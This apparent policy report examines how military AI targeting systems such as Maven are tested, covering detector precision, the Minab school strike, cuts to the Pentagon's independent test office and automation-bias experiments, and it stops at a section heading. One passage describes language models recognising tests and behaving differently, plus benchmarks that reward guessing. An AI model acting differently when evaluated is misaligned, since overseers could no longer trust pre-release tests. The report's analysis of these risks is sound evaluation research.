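The detector with 2% precision could still be valuable to analysts, but it would be disastrous in a drone that attacked whatever it flagged. It cuts 100,000 objects to 5,090 and loses only five targets, so analysts have about 95% less to look at. A satellite company's chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

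The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, its firing rules and its autonomous operation. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises DoD, later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very small rate of misclassification was likely to cause a tragedy.

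### Enemies who hide, deceive and jam

An enemy, unlike the weather, reacts to a new detector. According to Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the Russians camouflage them. He thought it worked better in large offensives against targets without camouflage. His figure is an estimate, not the result of a controlled test, but a drone maker has little reason to understate its technology's performance.

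A system's success rate in one war may not carry over to another, even if its software stays the same. Many Iranian military installations were large and fixed, which made them much easier to find than a vehicle under netting in Donetsk.

Decoys reduce precision. Suppose a valley holds 10 real missile launchers and 30 inflatable copies good enough to fool the software. Even a detector that never mistook a barn or a truck for a launcher would have a precision of only 25%. Engineers can train the detector on pictures of the copies, but the enemy can then build better copies.

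Jamming disrupts a drone's radio link, so a drone can fail even when its software recognizes targets well. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and CSIS reports that most fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. If recognition software finds 95% of targets on a benchmark, but jamming cuts the link on 40% of flights before the operator can approve a strike, at most 57% of flights can succeed.

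More autonomy would reduce this dependence, but it would also mean using software for tasks that are harder to test. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but according to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone that can reliably plan its route, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it on its own, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

### Old records and the Minab school

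The worst known targeting error of the Iran war came from an outdated record. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring military compound.

DoD has not published its inquiry, but Bloomberg reported on it in September after speaking to officials involved. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised the findings. US databases still listed the site as military, although builders had apparently finished walling the school off by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the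 main database.

An image-recognition benchmark would not have exposed this failure. Software could have recognised the building perfectly and still passed on the wrong label, because the label came from a database. If testers had used the same database as their answer key, they would have marked "military" as correct.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error probably caused the strike. Former officers made the same case in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), adding that DoD mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists. But Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on Maven among the causes, along with the old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian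 harm. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and software helped them act on it quickly. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If one record in 200 were badly out of date, a force that struck 50 targets a day would hit a wrong target about every four days, with time to investigate in between. At 1,000 a day, it would hit five wrong targets in a day, before anyone had investigated the first.

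Accounts differ on whether any software warned of the problem. Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. But three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Perhaps the alerts were in a different tool, or warned only about the age of a file, not about the school.

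### Users who find new jobs for the software

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". If some users thought Maven was checking the data, they were relying on it for a task that Palantir said was never part of the job. Tests of Maven's intended functions would not have measured how well it did that task.

Maven's role has also grown. CSIS points out that it was built for intelligence and targeting, but DoD now treats it as the main system for linking the forces' command systems. Good results in intelligence and targeting are weak evidence that Maven can handle different tasks, such as planning missions and keeping thousands of drones out of each other's way.

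The volume of work has also grown. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before DoD added language models and about 5,000 afterwards. At the same error rate, five times as many targets would mean five times as many errors a day. A trial that gave analysts an hour for each target would not predict their results when they have minutes. Defense One (2026) argued that Minab showed targeting moving faster than people could validate it.

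Users can also do less with a system than its designers planned, so even a perfect score in a simulator doesn't guarantee that the system will help in the field. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in tests by DARPA, DoD's advanced research agency, at least one fighter pilot turned off the cockpit's AI assistant before it could help.

### Language models and agents

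Language models have all these problems and several of their own. One is that the test questions may have been in the model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions in the same style. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did so for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some families of models did worse on the new questions, while the leading models did about as well as before. Memorisation is therefore a reason to write new tests, but it does not explain every high score.

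For DoD, the risk that a model has already trained on the test questions is greatest when they come from published manuals and old exams. DoD can keep a classified test out of training data, but only if it does not give the test to suppliers who then train on it.

#### Tasks with no answer key

Developers can improve a model quickly on tasks that a computer can grade automatically, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. These tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A plan for an air campaign has no known correct answer, and its quality may remain unclear even after the fighting.

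In DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force exercise, human staff and AI tools wrote detailed plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of their plans would have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write theirs. The time needed to reach one sound plan would be a much better measure than the number of plans per second.

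One response is to use AI only where people can recognise a bad answer. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Luke Cropsey, who led the Air Force's work on its future battle network, favoured narrow uses for which officers still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. This limits the possible benefit, since AI could be most useful on problems too complex for people to judge unaided.

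Agents add another difficulty because they take many steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and it corrects none of them. Good agents notice and fix some of their errors, so the true figure could be much higher, but a test made of single questions cannot measure how much higher.

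#### Guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring teaches models to guess. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

Suppose an analyst asks which unit is using a building, and the model has a one-in-five chance of naming the right one. Guessing improves the model's benchmark score, but in use it gives the analyst, on average, four false identifications for every true one. A buyer can discourage such guesses by deducting a point for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right, so guessing raises the score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. For a question that could lead to a strike, the penalty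 should be far larger.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that such behaviour had become more common and made pre-release testing less reliable.

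A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in the field, which could skew its score in either direction. It may act with unusual care in a safety test and score too well. In Payne's simulated crises, recognising the game may instead have made the models more reckless. Invented country names and tidy scenarios make a test easy to recognise. Testers could make tests harder to tell apart from real use by replaying messy requests from real staff work, with the outcomes removed.

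### When fielded systems do well

AI does not always perform worse in the field. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that about a week into Maven's first combat trials, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. This figure is not comparable with the later 60% for tanks because the objects and conditions differed. But it shows that software can become useful quickly when its developers work alongside its users.

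*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI-supported systems largely performed their tasks as programmed in the war. The United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. A system can therefore work as designed while the war goes badly. DoD appears to have published no error rate for Maven in Iran, so the officials' favourable judgment of the systems is impossible to check.

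Software can also outperform people at its task and still contribute to a terrible result. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the survivor's claim that they were farm labourers on their way home, which the US military rejected. On a vehicle-detection benchmark, this would count as a success because there was a vehicle, but the detector could not determine whether the men in it were a threat.

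#### Combat as a test

CSIS makes the strongest argument for learning through use. Russia gains experience from every engagement, and CSIS argues that the United States cannot match that by deliberating. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. It grew one application at a time as the fighting created new needs, and it now links drones, sensors and intelligence. No test range combines real Russian jammers, exhausted crews and an enemy who changes tactics every week.

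CSIS recommends that US forces experiment in their own training and exercises, with systematic analysis after each mission, rather than leave this to combat. That keeps many of the benefits, although an exercise can only include the tricks that its planners think of.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check would take little effort, and a test that planted a few out-of-date records among good ones could have revealed the need for it before the war.

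Combat is also a poor test of false positives because crews often never learn whom they hit. Shabibi looked for signs that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found none. But DoD does not disclose which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year. Years of combat use have therefore not shown whether Maven made civilians more or less safe.

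To learn from its false positives, a force needs people to find out afterward who was hit. In early 2026, Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. A larger war may now produce far more data on how the software performs, but almost nobody is left to determine when it was wrong.

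## How operational testing is done and who checks it

Combat is a costly way to discover a system's faults, so armed forces try to find as many as they can beforehand. Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that searches for enemy armoured vehicles. Its software flags possible targets, and a soldier approves or rejects each one. Testing would go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
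|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Officials set out the targets, terrain, weather and acceptable errors | Goals that are vague or impossible to test | Whether the drone meets them |
| Model tests | Engineers run the software on images they kept out of its training | Errors on familiar kinds of image | Conditions absent from the images |
| Developmental tests | Engineers fly the whole drone, changing one condition at a time | Technical limits and the causes of faults | How ordinary soldiers cope in a fight |
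| Operational tests | Soldiers fly realistic missions against troops who hide and jam | Whether crew and drone succeed together | Rare failures and unfamiliar enemy tricks |
| Fielding decision | Senior officials weigh the results against the need | Known risks that somebody must accept | Faults that no test found |
| Monitoring | Units record flags, rejections and lost drones | Changes in performance | Targets that nobody noticed, and wrongful strikes that nobody investigated |
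| Retesting | Engineers repeat earlier tests on each update | Abilities that the update damaged | New faults that the old tests don't cover |

A requirement for "accurate target recognition" is too vague to test because it doesn't define failure. Testers could check a requirement that the drone find at least 85% of armoured vehicles in open country, with no more than one false flag per flying hour. The hourly limit also caps the number of false flags the soldier has to deal with, however rare real targets are. If the requirement leaves out snow and jamming, the drone could pass without being tested under either condition.

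If engineers shuffle the frames from one flight and use some to train the model and others to test it, nearly identical pictures of the same tank will appear in both sets, and the score will be too high. Reserving whole flights or locations for testing avoids this. The Army should also withhold some test images from the supplier, because a developer who tries 50 versions of a model on the same images and picks the best will be choosing partly by luck.

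In developmental tests, engineers might increase the jamming in steps until the drone loses its link. The Army can then see how much jamming stops the drone from working, which helps explain why it fails. But specialists often fly the drone in these tests, and the target vehicles may stay parked.

In operational tests, ordinary soldiers get the normal training, then fly against a live opposing force that moves and uses nets, decoys and jammers. Trackers on the vehicles let testers count the targets the software missed, the objects it wrongly flagged as targets, and the wrong flags that soldiers approved. Some crews should fly similar missions without the software. If they find as many vehicles and make fewer mistakes, the software isn't helping, even if it meets its requirements.

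These tests are expensive, so they are usually small. If crews flew 40 missions without approving a wrong target, the true rate of wrong approvals could still plausibly be as high as 7% per mission. Heavy jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so testers can't always jam as heavily as an enemy would.

### What the law requires before fielding

US law bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production (its first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing, according to Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. DOT&E then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law does not require the weapon to pass the tests, so officials can still buy one that did badly.

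This condition works less well for software. Limiting early production of a missile also limits the harm from a fault, because few units have it, but a supplier can copy a program to a thousand headquarters in an afternoon. The rule also covers only major programmes to acquire weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends targets.

### DoD's guidance on testing AI

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, contains the main rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests use real munitions to measure how well a weapon destroys targets or survives hits. The manual treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life, and it covers the people who use a system as well as the software. Each programme still has to decide what level of performance is good enough.

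An earlier study shows why DoD needed such guidance. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test AI. They recommended putting a senior leader in charge of the problem, training more people to test AI, and doing more research on deliberate attacks against AI systems. These findings predate the manual, so they are weak evidence of how the service tests AI now.

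### Software that changes every week

Operational test results go out of date faster for a drone whose software is regularly updated than for a rifle, which changes little after testing. If the drone's supplier updates the software every week and a test takes six months to plan, run and write up, the report will describe a version 26 updates old.

Small risks also add up. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of adding a serious fault that the engineers' automatic tests miss. Over 52 weekly updates, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%. Repeating the full operational test every week is impossible, so engineers and officials have proposed several partial solutions.

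With continuous testing, testers join the project at the start and run automatic checks on every version. They bring back real crews only for larger changes, such as a new sensor or a new way of displaying flags. This approach catches many faults early, but somebody has to decide which changes are large. A slight, one-line change to the confidence threshold could double the number of false flags.

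Simulation lets engineers run thousands of missions overnight, including some that are too dangerous to stage. The reliability of the results depends on how well the simulator represents snow, smoke and enemy behaviour. Engineers can check this by using the simulator to predict the results of real flights before they happen. Accurate predictions for flights over a desert would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate for flights over a city.

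The Army could also limit the drone's use until it has more evidence. It might at first allow flights only over open ground without civilians, then allow harder missions as results come in. The danger is that commanders approve hard missions based on a good record that covers only easy ones.

Finally, software can monitor the drone. If soldiers normally reject 10% of its flags and this rises to 30% after an update, the drone could return to the previous version. But if soldiers approve almost everything, the rejection rate will stay low however bad the flags are.

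DoD's policies include only some of these ideas. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compared the policies with leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and using digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a real system. GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Those last two routes account for most of DoD's spending on weapons. A drone bought as a weapon could therefore be tested more slowly than its software would be if bought separately.

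To deal with updates, the House's draft would have DoD set rules for the "rapid revalidation" of autonomous systems and of AI that influences the use of force, according to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The draft would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including ones found in testing.

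### Cuts to the independent test office

DOT&E oversees operational tests, but the armed services usually run them. The services must give DOT&E their records and data and let it send observers on request, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. DOT&E's director can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval. In developmental testing, where many AI faults first appear, the director may only advise.

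In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He projected savings of $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that his order called some of the office's work "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and that he concluded the office slowed weapons delivery.

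DOT&E's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile defence system, may also have helped prompt the cuts to its staff. Albon (2025) reports this in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, citing unnamed sources.

Some posts later returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers for each unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
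|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The posts for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126. The other 37 may have belonged to two units that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies. The cyber unit is nearly back to its earlier number of posts, but the land unit, which would naturally cover an Army drone, has about a quarter of the posts it had before.

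The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of listed programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

Staff told GAO that they were covering more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters for the Army's drone because electronic warfare includes jamming. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), the staff also lost access to a contractor-managed central database of test results for about two months.

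Coverage is thinnest for fast-track projects. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier projects, but in February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its list. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required operational and live-fire tests. GAO concluded that the cuts made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

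#### The missing public reports

DOT&E must report to Congress every year by 31 January. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. On 30 July the office removed 25 years of annual reports from its website because adversaries might use AI to work out secrets from them, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security* (2026).

The concern is reasonable in principle, since AI can combine small details from thousands of pages. But adversaries had years to copy the old reports, so removing them now probably does little for security. The removal does make it harder for the public and outside researchers to check how weapons performed. POGO, a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, wrote that the removal appeared to violate federal law.

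### What Congress did

The cuts worried members of both chambers. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them, noting an "increasing need" for independent testing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The fiscal 2026 defence act then required each year's budget request to include enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. But DoD's fiscal 2027 request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The act did not specify an amount, so DoD could argue that the smaller sum was enough.

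Congress also ordered a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May 2026. In mid-November, Congress had still not settled the office's fiscal 2027 budget, and the defence spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft.

The defence policy bill that negotiators agreed in December has several sections on testing, according to the contents list published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The details below come from each chamber's earlier version, which the negotiators may have changed.

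- **Section 212** deals with DOT&E's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". The House version, on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, would require enough deputies to supervise the office's work and would make them all members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of civil servants. The previous deputies had standing similar to that of a two-star general, but the reorganisation gave their roles to lower-ranking staff.
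- **Section 217** deals with places to test. The House version would give DoD 180 days to set up a digital directory of test facilities across the country, including private ones. DoD could also open regional hubs in the United States or abroad. In choosing sites, it would have to consider whether the region helps to simulate realistic threats and weather.
- **Section 218** would amend an alternative test pathway from the fiscal 2026 act. That act gave some software and fast-moving programmes access to the pathway without guaranteeing it, according to War on the Rocks. In the Senate version, on Bill Sponsor, one subsection would refer to programmes on DoD's software acquisition pathway instead of "software and covered hardware". That would apparently exclude some hardware from the subsection.

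Section 225 would require test and training corridors for small drones. Together, these sections could give testers better places to run tests and restore some of their seniority. But the House wording of section 212 would not set a minimum number of staff, so DOT&E could regain high-ranking deputies with few people to supervise.

### The test range and methods in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 called for an AI test range and standard methods for testing AI, which could help all the national security agencies. The methods and a roadmap that should include the range were due by early October, but neither had appeared publicly by early December. The White House also made the range subject to available funding, so a finished roadmap would not mean that anyone had started building the range.

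The memorandum gives DOT&E no part in either task. DoD was to submit the methods through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), together with the director of national intelligence. The NSA specializes mainly in intelligence and secure systems, and the methods must cover the upkeep of "high-security AI systems". The methods may therefore be better at showing whether an enemy can tamper with a model than whether a tired crew can use it well. Common methods would still help agencies compare suppliers' claims and reuse each other's results.

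### Whether independent testing is worth the delay

In November 2025, Hegseth defended faster buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that DoD should accept more failed purchases so that troops face less danger from old equipment. Complaints about DOT&E predate this administration. Defense Daily reported that the House Armed Services Committee once made the office the first target of an effort to speed up purchases.

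Critics of the office can point to the Predator drone, which DOT&E reported in October 2001 was neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in bad weather. The drone was already flying over Afghanistan, where it became one of the war's most useful aircraft. The testers had compared it with its formal requirements, but commanders cared more that it could watch a place for hours without risking a pilot. Still, the report did not stop them from using it, because DOT&E has no veto.

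Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 in response to inadequate tests and weapons failures. The services had tested missiles against dummy targets that did not behave like Soviet jets, according to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* also cites malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which the defense secretary cancelled in 1985 after further tests.

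The Bradley armoured vehicle illustrates the risk of letting programmes evaluate themselves. Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about its performance, and in 1986 Congress made DOT&E responsible for live-fire testing, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Even without lying, a manager whose career depends on a drone could get a flattering result by choosing a clear day, an inexperienced opposing force and a test area that looks like the drone's training images.

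It is harder to establish how much delay independent testing causes. In 2011 DOT&E reviewed dozens of late programmes and concluded that faults in the weapons had caused far more delay than the testing had. DOT&E was judging its own work, but its conclusion is plausible, because a test that finds a serious fault late in a programme will delay the programme even if the test takes only a few weeks.

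Finding those faults earlier would help both sides. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that written submissions around the confirmation hearing of Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead DOT&E, supported involving the office earlier and combining developmental and operational tests. That would save time, but it needs more testers at the start of a programme, and DOT&E now has far fewer. Testers who spend years with a development team may also become reluctant to fail its product, so someone outside the team should still review the final results.

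The Senate committee's bill would have DOT&E ensure that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. But according to PolicyRisk, it would also make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for those systems. As with the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, this could mean that the commander judging whether a weapon is ready also wants it quickly.

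## Whether human approval works as a check on the machine

Testing cannot find every fault, so armed forces also rely on people to catch a system's mistakes before anyone fires. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Experiments and past accidents support this warning and suggest that the conditions of a review matter at least as much as whether it takes place.

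### Three forms of oversight

A person can approve each strike, supervise a weapon and intervene to stop it, or set limits in advance and let the weapon act within them. People usually call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

| Form of oversight | How it would work for the truck | When a person can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Nothing happens until a commander approves an attack on this truck | Before the attack |
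| Supervising with a power to stop | The drone attacks the truck unless an operator cancels | In the seconds or minutes before impact |
| Setting limits in advance | The drone may attack any military truck in one valley for 30 minutes | Only while planning the mission |

Inattention has opposite effects under approval and supervision. A drone that needs approval to attack a truck will not attack if the approver falls asleep, but a drone that attacks unless a supervisor stops it will go ahead.

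Real operations often mix these forms. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying towards those targets after losing the radio link, according to Just Security. Operators in such a case do approve the strike, but they cannot withdraw their approval once the link is lost.

### What an approver needs

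For approval to work as a check, the officer who reviews the flagged truck needs at least five things:

- **Time** to look at more than the picture on the screen.
- **Independent information**, such as a second camera or a recent report from the ground, and not just the image that the software used.
- **Knowledge of the system's errors**, for instance that it often mislabels farm trucks at dusk.
- **Authority to refuse** without first persuading a superior.
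- **No penalty for refusing.** Hegseth's counter-drone order has officials record each refusal as a "risk of inaction". A similar rule for targets, with no matching record of mistaken approvals, would push officers towards saying yes.

An officer who reviews 100 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has at most six minutes for each. If meals, briefings and the handover take two hours, the limit falls to 4.8 minutes.

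Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the officer has to find older footage and compare it with the database. The officer then has time to check only 32 of the 100 recommendations. Approving the other 68 at a glance would hardly be a check on the software, and if its precision is 75%, about 17 of those 68 are not targets.

| Recommendations a day | Officers needed at 6 minutes each | Officers needed at 15 minutes each |
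|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 342 | 5 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 63 | 157 |

US forces hit an average of 342 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. That average is based on a total of 13,000 targets, a figure from Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, reported by AFCEA, a military communications association. Stanley also said that the Army teaches a single fire support cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day, and that the force was at times executing more than 1,000 a day. Even the average would require about 25 such cells.

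DoD has not published how many people reviewed those targets or how long they took. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven is a tool to "amplify human judgment" and reported that its users had quadrupled and its daily AI data use had grown eightfold. Daily data use per user therefore doubled, which is at best a rough sign of a heavier workload.

Working more slowly without AI has drawbacks too. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had too few analysts and often left "a lot of information on the floor". Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that people in the Iran war merely approved strikes in seconds. A specialist told CBS News that the military was striking "the majority" of roughly a thousand potential targets a day, so reviewers evidently set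 some aside, though this doesn't show how many bad targets they approved.

The pressure to review targets quickly will probably grow. A new tool for commanders is meant to produce target options in seconds, according to Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). Once software can find a target that quickly, human review is the slowest step left, and commanders in a hurry will try to shorten it.

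### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments relevant to targeting measure only the first error.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

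They changed it in 23% of these rounds. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that a lot makes them more careful.

However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve therefore measures how much people relied on the AI, but not how often relying on it hurt them.

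Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured the harm more directly in a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had been to university, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched in an estimated 8% or so of rounds and the civilians in about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

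This result is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason for it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52% for the civilians. Taking a 12-minute survey for course credit is also very different from working the ninth hour of a wartime shift.

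#### When people cannot check the answer

Civilians deferred to AI far more in two other studies, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

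| | First study (135 people) | Second study (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Most participants still deferred to the robot, whose advice was in effect random.

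Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real targeting. The results are also not directly comparable with the cadets', because the 58% and 67% figures cover only disagreements. But it probably matters a great deal that people in the aircraft test could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while people in the drone test had only a fading memory. This suggests that independent information is more useful than a reminder that the machine can be wrong.

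People may also defer to advice in general, not just to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them (48%) changed their choice, with almost the same share for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The choice had no right answer, and no group chose again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway.

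*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve people's performance when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A rule that lets officers approve a target when they feel sure would therefore be weakest at the end of a shift, when they are tired.

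### When people trust the machine too little

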